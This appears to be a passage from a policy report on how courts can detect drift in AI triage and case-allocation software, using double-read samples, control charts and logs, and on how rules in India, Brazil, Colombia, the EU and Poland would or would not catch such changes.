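In the Los Angeles audit, readers sometimes disagreed even with detailed guidelines. Three law students labelled each case independently, spending an average of 14.1 minutes on it, and the researchers used the majority view. For five of the seven requirements, agreement ranged from 88% to 97%, and Cohen's kappa from 0.50 to 0.77. On the other two, the readers found every case valid. All seven requirements were fairly factual, such as whether the file proved the date of the last payment. Agreement on whether an appeal raises a new legal question would probably be lower.

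Double reading lets a court measure this. Suppose two lawyers each read the 400 returned appeals. One marks 14 as wrongly returned and the other marks 12, with six appearing on both lists. They agree on 386 files, or 96.5%, but kappa is only 0.44. The court has six clear errors and 14 disputed ones, so the error rate lies between 1.5% and 5%, depending on who is right. A senior lawyer can decide the disputed files. If several involve the same open legal question, such as the registration date in the medicine claim, the justices could settle that question for everyone.

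Disagreement also increases the number of files a court needs to check. Suppose a single reader finds 90% of the wrong returns but also objects to 1% of the correct ones. The measured error rate is 2.3% in the first year and 3.7% in the second, a smaller relative increase than the real one. Detecting the increase therefore takes about 2,560 files a year instead of 1,530. A second reader can remove most of the false alarms by checking the few dozen files that the first reader marked. These are mixed with unmarked files so that the second reading is also blind.

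Readers can make some mistakes and still detect a change, but they must be equally strict in both periods. The court should keep some files from the first year and have the same people read them again, mixed in with files from the second year. If the readers have become stricter, they will find more errors in the old files than they did the first time. They should apply the law in force when the court routed each appeal, since a later ruling does not make an earlier return mistaken.

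### Checks that complement the sample

Reading a sample can reveal almost any kind of change, but it is slow and does not identify the cause. Other checks are faster or more specific.

In parallel sorting, analysts route a small random share of new appeals without seeing the software's suggestions, while the software labels the same appeals in the background. The sample covers every track and gives the court new labels that the software has not influenced. It also helps measure how much analysts defer to the software. If they choose Theme 500 for 8% of appeals when working alone and for 12% when they see suggestions, the suggestions are changing their decisions. The Colombian court's plan for repeated hand labelling in PretorIA is similar to parallel sorting.

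A fixed test set is a collection of past appeals with carefully checked labels, which the court runs through the software before every update. It can show within hours that a new version treats some appeals differently. The set should include enough appeals on rare themes, and the court should keep all of its appeals out of the training data. But a fixed set cannot reveal a change in incoming cases, and its labels go out of date when the law changes.

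Control charts, which factories use to monitor production, can track the share of cases sent down each track every month. The court calculates the normal share p from past data and investigates any month that falls outside the limits

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of cases that month. In the invented court, suppose housing benefits account for 250 appeals a month and the court normally returns 70% of them. The limits are about 61% and 79%. If all 750 additional wrong returns came from this subject, its share of returns would rise to 95%, and the chart would reveal the change in the first month. A chart for the whole court would be far less sensitive, and would show nothing at all if returns on another subject fell by the same number.

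The court should draw separate charts for types of litigant, such as public bodies, companies, people with a lawyer and people without one. But more charts produce more false alarms. With 200 charts, chance alone would put about six monthly results a year outside the limits. A real shift may also be correct, for instance because the court has just decided a theme and can now return the appeals it settles. Staff should therefore use the charts to choose which files to read. The charts' subject categories should come from a source other than the triage software, because a change in the software's labels could distort the chart meant to detect it.

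Logs help staff find the cause of a change. For every case, the court would record the software version, the instructions and threshold in force, the suggestion, and what the analyst did with it. If housing returns jumped on the day of an update, staff should check the update first. If the software did not change that month, they should look at the cases and the law.

A court could also use the logs to calculate the override rate, the share of suggestions that analysts reject. A fall in this rate is ambiguous by itself, but the court can use the blind sample to interpret it, because wrong returns will have increased only if analysts have stopped checking. The STF already stores VICTOR's suggestions, so it could probably calculate override rates by theme if it also keeps the analysts' final choices.

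### Poland's disputed case lottery

The best-known public dispute about court allocation software, in Poland, involves suspicions rather than a proven fault. In 2018 the justice ministry introduced a system to assign cases to judges at random. According to the Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, qualitative evidence suggested that the assignments were not random, but nobody had tested this quantitatively. The ministry published descriptions of the algorithm but refused to release its source code.

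A court upheld the refusal. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that the judges feared disclosure would help outsiders interfere with the draw, and thought specialised bodies such as the state audit office (NIK) should scrutinise the system. NIK did include it in an audit of court IT projects. Mazur (2025), a deputy justice minister, told parliament in November 2025 that the ministry had commissioned a security audit that would also examine the source code.

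The Polish Ministry of Justice has since become more open about versions. Its *Dokumentacja analytyczna* (2025) describes how the system draws a judge and states that version 1.18 went into operation on 24 June 2025. Outsiders can use a public record like this to at least check whether a change in results coincides with a new version.

Source code shows how the draw should work, and a security audit can find ways to tamper with it. A list of past assignments would allow a more direct test of whether the draw is fair. Suppose ten judges in one division should have equal chances and the system assigns 1,000 cases. Each judge should receive about 100, and in a fair draw a given judge's total will fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. A judge with 150 cases would be more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A real test would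 need to account for leave, part-time work and specialisation, but anyone with the assignments and the judges' official shares could run it without seeing the code.

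## What the rules require, and whether they would catch a change in routing

A court can read a random sample of its returned appeals without a new law, but an overloaded court is more likely to do so if a rule requires it. No rule in India, Brazil, Colombia or the European Union expressly requires this. The rules differ on whether they classify triage as high-risk or merely administrative, who approves updates, who audits the software and what litigants learn about it.

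### Listing as an administrative task in India

India's rules are still a draft. A committee of three judges prepared the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) and released them for comment on 3 June 2026. The regulations would cover every court and tribunal in the country. The Chief Justice of India would set the date they take effect in the Supreme Court, and each high court's chief justice would set the date for that court and those below it.

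The draft divides a court's work into adjudicatory functions, which apply the law to facts to determine someone's rights, and administrative functions, which cover everything else. Regulation 3 names preparing cause lists, listing matters and scrutinising defects as administrative functions. Regulation 19 permits AI for all of these and for "docket prioritisation", provided the competent authority approves the use in writing and officers supervise and verify it.

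Under Regulation 8(3), classing a tool as administrative can exempt its outputs from checking. Staff must normally take reasonable care to check an AI output before they use it, though an officer can skip the check by recording reasons in writing. For tools used only for administrative functions, staff can skip it as a class once the AI Secretariat, the office that supports each court's AI committee, certifies that the tools have "established reliability". The draft does not define reliability or give the certificate an expiry date. It also leaves unclear whether this waiver overrides Regulation 19, which requires officers to verify permitted uses. If it does, a certified program could put thousands of petitions in order without anyone checking their places in the queue.

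Other provisions are stricter. Regulation 16 bans AI for predicting the outcome of disputes, so a court could not use it to rank petitions by their chance of success. Regulation 12 requires extra safeguards, including mandatory human review and independent oversight, where AI poses a higher risk to personal liberty or any lawful right. A lawyer could argue that this rule covers docket prioritisation, since a detained person whose petition ranks low may stay in custody longer. But the draft does not list high-risk uses, and it does not define the term "High-Risk AI Tools", which appears in a clause on vendor contracts.

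The secretariat can also approve an administrative tool within 30 days if the tool uses none of the parties' personal data and resembles one already approved. A program that ranks matters by subject code and filing date might qualify, but one that reads whole petitions should not, because petitions are full of personal data.

### Would India's safeguards reveal a longer wait?

Suppose the Supreme Court adopts a tool that ranks petitions by urgency. Lawyers learn which words raise a petition's rank, and over the following year petitions from prisoners without lawyers move down the list. Their typical wait grows from 30 days to 45, although nobody has changed the software and no single listing looks wrong.

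| Regulation | Requirement | Would it reveal the longer wait? |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Technical and ethical impact assessment before approval | No, because the change comes later |
| 36 | Optional test in an isolated environment before full deployment | No, for the same reason |
| 37 | Register of approved systems, assessments, audits and incidents | Only if an audit or incident report had already found it |
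| 38 | Technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year | Yes, if auditors compare waiting times by type of litigant |
| 39 | Database of incidents; officers report errors with possible legal consequences at once | Only if an officer recognises the pattern |
| 43 | Notice to parties when AI materially assists in managing their case | Unlikely, because a prisoner would not learn how long others wait |
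| 46 | Vendor contracts must forbid retraining on court data without written approval | No, because nobody retrained the model |
| 52 | Special remedy for harm from a prohibited use | No, because prioritisation is a permitted use |

The yearly audit offers the best chance of catching a change in routing, but the draft does not specify what auditors must examine. If they ran last year's petitions through the tool again, they would get the same ranking and find nothing wrong. They would find the longer wait by comparing hearing dates, which the court already has. Even then, a change that began just after one audit could continue for almost a year before the next.

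Audits must also take place "in-house". Regulation 38 forbids courts from sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party for an audit outside their premises. The draft doesn't explain this rule, but there are good reasons for it. Court files contain details about children, victims of crime and people's health. A leaked ranking model would also let a law firm test different wordings until its petitions ranked highest. The court's own officers know the law and can read every file, which an outside technician usually cannot.

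The main weakness of this arrangement is that the secretariat has too many roles. It certifies administrative tools as reliable, grants the fast approvals and audits software from private suppliers. If an audit found a certified tool unreliable, it would also show that the secretariat had made a mistake. A court could reduce this conflict without releasing any code, for example by having retired judges or outside lawyers read a sample of petitions on its premises. The ban on audits outside the premises seems to allow this, although "in-house" could mean that only the court's own staff may take part.

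The register would be more useful if it recorded software versions. *Order in the Digital Court*, the Supreme Court Observer's analysis of the draft, warns that suppliers often update commercial models without public notice, so a system could go through several versions within months of its approval. The analysis says the register would record software versions, but Regulation 37 does not list version updates among the required entries. The competent authority prescribes the register's form and could add them. Courts may publish the register on their websites, subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security.

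Regulation 46 requires contracts with private suppliers to prohibit retraining, fine-tuning or modifying a model with court data unless the AI committee agrees in writing. This would stop a supplier from quietly training a ranking tool on last year's listings. It would not cover a new version trained on other data, an edited instruction or a changed threshold. The draft also applies the rule only to private entities, excluding bodies that the government owns, controls or manages. IIT Madras, which helped build the court's defect checker, is a public institute, so it would probably fall outside the rule.

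A strict limit on retraining can also do harm. When the law or the mix of cases changes, a model may need recent examples to keep sorting well, as the Ukrainian experiments showed. An AI committee that meets every three months, the longest interval the draft allows, could delay a necessary correction unless it could approve one between meetings.

Courts must tell parties, in a timely and accessible way, when an AI tool materially assists in any aspect of case management that may affect their proceedings. This duty covers all the uses that Regulation 19 permits. Few courts now tell litigants this much about sorting. But a prisoner who knew that software had ranked their petition would still need other prisoners' waiting times to see that the sorting had changed.

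If the prisoner found out, the special remedy in Regulation 52 would be hard to use, because it covers only harm from prohibited uses. The prisoner could argue that Regulation 20 prohibited the tool because it was opaque and materially affected personal liberty. That argument would fail if the tool's rankings could be explained, even if they were bad. Regulation 53 preserves other legal remedies, and high courts may create procedures for wider grievances about AI.

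### What Indian lawyers object to

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in that court, made the objection most relevant to triage. According to the legal news site LiveLaw, the association says that listing urgent matters and identifying defects can substantially affect litigants' rights, though the draft treats both as administrative. It wants courts to restrict AI in any administrative function that materially affects a case's outcome. It also warns that judges and staff with heavy workloads may defer to the software.

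This is a strong objection to the waiver in Regulation 8(3), but it does not show that courts should keep AI out of listing altogether, because it also applies to the registry's manual work, where a tired clerk can misjudge urgency. A narrower amendment would remove listing and defect scrutiny from the class-wide waiver and require the court to check a sample of the results.

The association also sees a contradiction in the draft, which requires explainable systems yet lets courts use opaque ones under heightened scrutiny. In its view, modern generative AI cannot truly explain its outputs, so courts should not use it for high-risk tasks. Simpler software can avoid this problem, as PretorIA's hand-written rules did. But even a perfect explanation of one petition's rank would not show that prisoners in general were waiting longer.

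The association called for immediate audits of tools the court already uses, including AI-assisted electronic filing. The draft would give the secretariat a year from the date the regulations take effect to review existing tools, but there is no such date yet, so the review has no deadline.

The association also argues that the Supreme Court's power to regulate its own practice, under Article 145 of the constitution, gives it no authority over the high courts, which have their own rule-making powers. If the association is right, the draft could bind high courts only if they adopted it, but the Supreme Court could still regulate its own cause lists.

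However, the association opposes mandatory transparency for its own members. Choudhury, in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*, reports that it wants to delete the duty to disclose AI use in filings. It argues that lawyers are already responsible for everything they file, and that disclosure could prejudice a litigant or influence the judge. It proposes that lawyers instead certify that they have personally verified their citations. That would help against invented precedents, but it would not show a court how AI was changing the wording of the petitions its software sorts.

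Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate-on-record, told the Supreme Court Observer that using AI in listing could make the allocation of cases more transparent, in a system that leaves wide discretion to the Chief Justice as master of the roster. Asked about the greatest danger, Dwivedi replied, "None that I foresee." Software would apply the same criteria to every petition, but whoever chose those criteria would hold much of that discretion, and the draft does not require courts to publish the criteria. Dwivedi also warned that software can assess only what the pleadings contain, and that lawyers present a case in their client's favour. He suggested that courts may have to impose costs for inaccurate pleadings.

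The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July. Justice P.S. Narasimha, who chairs the committee, promised the association extensive deliberation in the following weeks. An article from about late November 2026 on the Hindi news site Jagran still describes the rules as a draft.

### Brazil's two risk lists

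Brazil already has binding rules. *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ, 2025), replaced Resolution 332 of 2020, which the council had written with older software in mind. It took effect 120 days after publication. Courts had until March 2026, 12 months after publication, to adapt the systems they already used.

An annex lists high-risk and low-risk uses, and two entries on the low-risk list involve sorting. One covers classifying and grouping cases under human supervision. The other covers detecting relevant precedents, provided the software only supports the court's internal work and does not replace human assessment. The high-risk list includes reaching conclusions about how a legal rule or precedent applies to specific facts.

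Theme matching can fall under either entry. In the case of the patient who sued for a costly medicine, a program that suggests Theme 6 has detected a precedent, which is low-risk. The analyst who decides that Theme 6 governs the claim has applied a precedent to facts. If the analyst confirms the suggestion without reading the file, the program has in effect made that decision, and the use looks high-risk. The software is the same in both cases, so its correct classification depends on how carefully people check its suggestions.

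Each court classifies its own systems. For low-risk software, it may do so when it starts using the software, before anyone knows how often analysts will reject a suggestion. A court that later measured the rejection rate could find that the system no longer qualified as low-risk.

The STJ's planned admissibility software is also a borderline case. It would compare appeals with the grounds of refusal. The STJ could call this preparation for a judge's decision, since the low-risk list includes tasks that prepare for a high-risk one. A critic could reply that whether an appeal rebuts those grounds is the question the judge has to answer.

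A national committee on AI in the judiciary can reclassify a system on its own initiative or at someone's reasoned request. When it reviews the risk lists, it must consider whether harm would be hard to reverse, particularly where software automatically moves court cases in a significant way. This criterion suits triage well, because an appeal sent back to a lower court seldom returns. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society all have seats on the committee, but only judges and members or staff of the CNJ can vote.

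| | Low-risk system | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Periodic monitoring and review, with no fixed interval | Regular audits and continuous monitoring |
| Impact assessment | Only if the national committee orders one | Required, with published conclusions |
| Entry in the national catalogue, Sinapses | Before the system goes into use | Before development begins |
| New versions | The court must keep the entry up to date as the system develops | The court must update the entry for every new phase or relevant version |
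| Records | Logs must show where the software produced something automatically | Also operating logs for checking accuracy, where technically possible |

The stated purpose of monitoring a low-risk system is to make sure it is still low-risk. A court could do this by confirming that a person still approves every theme. The court would then miss a rise in wrongly returned appeals from 1.5% to 3%, because a person would have approved those too.

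Two other articles might require more. Article 8 calls for continuous validation of tools that support judicial decisions and for periodic reports on how they affect fair, impartial and efficient judgment. Article 39 applies to every AI system in the judiciary and requires courts to publish the results achieved, the system's performance and the risk of errors. Read broadly, these articles require a court to know roughly how many appeals its triage misroutes. But the text also allows a narrower reading that is much easier to meet, under which processing times and an accuracy figure from stored files would be enough.

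### What outsiders can learn in Brazil

Brazil's rules on versions are better than those in the Indian draft. Electronic case systems must show on their main screen which AI models they use, the version of each, and when this information was last updated. Courts must review this information at least every 12 months and whenever a model or version changes significantly. If returns on one subject rose sharply in May, a lawyer could check whether a new version was introduced that month. A changed threshold might not appear on the screen, because the model version would be the same.

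Article 12 could fill that gap. It gives the bar, public defenders, prosecutors and government lawyers access, where applicable, to audit and monitoring reports and to a system's settings throughout its life. A public defender's office might use it to ask whether a court had raised the cutoff for flagging new questions, which could expose an unrecorded change of policy.

Courts must also keep a copy of the dataset behind each relevant version. If storing every copy long-term is impracticable, a court may delete old ones, but no sooner than a year after they become obsolete. Many suspended cases last much longer than that. A worker whose claim waited three years under the wrong theme might find that the data behind the original label had been deleted.

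Litigants have a right to clear information about the use of AI in the services courts provide them, including that its suggestions are not binding. Courts can give this information through notices in their systems or general guides. The resolution does not expressly require courts to tell an appellant that software suggested the theme under which the appeal was sent back.

Courts have 72 hours to report an adverse event after they identify it. The definition covers incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A faulty update that sent every housing appeal to the wrong track would qualify, but if mistakes increased slowly, there would be no obvious point when the 72 hours began.

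Monteiro and Lins, in *Algorithmic Governance in the Judiciary*, criticise the resolution for regulatory gaps and a lack of robust, binding technical structures. They are writing about data protection, but the criticism also applies to drift. The resolution imposes many general duties to monitor and report, but requires courts to make few measurements.

The resolution does not bind the STF, the court that uses VICTOR. The STF held in 2005 that the CNJ has no authority over it, though the CNJ can regulate the STJ and the lower courts. The STF can choose to follow the resolution, but if it did, the refusal to publish regular performance reports on VICTOR would be hard to reconcile with Article 39.

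Congress could bind all courts by statute. In December 2024 the Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's text, systems that help judges establish facts and apply the law are high-risk where they endanger individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law, but systems that support administrative work are excluded. The bill would therefore leave the classification of theme matching about as uncertain as it is now. The STJ's new relevance filter makes it more urgent to settle that classification.

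### Colombia's principles and the court's own procedure

Colombia's main ruling on AI in courts, the Constitutional Court's T-323 of 2024, concerned a judge's use of ChatGPT, not triage. The judge, in Cartagena, had put questions to the chatbot in a case about a child with autism. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had made the decision and set out the reasons for it before using ChatGPT. It set out principles for judges who use AI, such as transparency, responsibility, privacy and human control, and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

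The council adopted its guidelines in December 2024. Like the ruling, they mainly cover responsible use by individual judges and staff. The idea that AI must not replace human reasoning is easy to apply to a judge who asks a chatbot about a case, but harder to apply to PretorIA. Staff do all the reasoning about the rulings they read, and the risk comes from rulings that never appear in their search results.

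The Constitutional Court's older rules on selection are more useful here. If the court treated a major change to PretorIA's categories as a new methodology, the full chamber would have to endorse it. The staff unit must also report problems, which could include a category of rulings that the software had begun to miss, although nobody has to look for such a category.

In a later ruling, T-067 of 2025, the Constitutional Court ordered the release of the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, and treated the transparency of algorithms as part of the right to public information. Researchers could cite the ruling to ask for PretorIA's code, which the court had said it would publish. If PretorIA still uses hand-written rules, the code would show which wordings it looks for. Someone would still have to read unlabelled rulings to find the ones it misses.

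### Europe's test of effect on individual cases

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III lists systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61, in the act's explanatory introduction, excludes purely ancillary administrative activities that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff.

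The Indian draft treats listing as administrative whatever its effect on a litigant. But under recital 61, a court that calls its triage administrative must also be able to say that the triage has no effect on justice in individual cases. It would be difficult to say that about a program whose suggestions send appeals back to a lower court.

Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exception covers, among others, systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment by a person. Recital 53 gives the example of software that classifies incoming documents into categories. The document recognition step in a system like VICTOR would fit this example well.

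Theme matching is harder to classify. A supplier could call it preparation, since an analyst assesses the suggestion afterwards. But once a theme has an answer, assigning a case to it largely decides the case, so the suggestion can materially influence the outcome if analysts tend to accept it. The supplier is the first to classify the system and must document that assessment, although regulators can disagree. Brazil's low-risk list has similar entries for preparatory tasks and for detecting patterns in decisions, so the same argument can arise there.

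If the system counted as high-risk, its supplier and the court would have duties that relate to drift. The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and the court must monitor the system in operation. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the act, but for court software the supplier carries out that assessment itself. Courts must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is less time than many appeals take. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

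These rules do not expressly require a court to read the cases its software filtered out. A supplier's data could cover only suggestions that analysts had confirmed, which can hide a decline in performance.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on that date.

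Guidance from international bodies is broader and not binding. In 2018, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter under which courts should respect fundamental rights, avoid discrimination, ensure quality and security, make their methods open to outside audit, and keep users in control. In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines for courts and tribunals whose principles include human oversight and auditability. A court could cite either document to justify checking its filtered-out cases, but it could also claim to follow both without checking them.

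### The rules compared

| Question | India: draft regulations | Brazil: Resolution 615 | Colombia: rulings, guidelines and selection rules | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft; comments closed in July 2026 | In force, but not binding on the STF | In force | In force; high-risk duties delayed under the May 2026 agreement |
| Is triage high-risk? | Listing and defect checks are administrative; no list of high-risk uses | Usually low-risk if a person really assesses each match | No specific risk class for selection software | Disputed; depends on its effect on individual cases |
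| Who approves updates? | AI committee, for retraining by private suppliers on court data; no general rule | The court itself; the national committee can reclassify the system | Full chamber, if the change counts as a new methodology | Supplier reassesses substantial modifications to high-risk systems |
| Who audits? | The court, in-house, at least once a year | The court; the national committee can order audits, including external ones | No regular software audit specified | Supplier and court monitor high-risk systems; regulators can investigate |
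| Must anyone examine filtered-out cases? | Not expressly; a yearly audit could include them | Not expressly; Articles 8 and 39 could support it | Not expressly; staff must report problems they detect | Not expressly; performance monitoring could include them |
| Do litigants learn that AI helped sort their case? | Yes, if it materially assisted | General information about AI use | No specific duty for selection | Yes, if a high-risk system helped make a decision about them |
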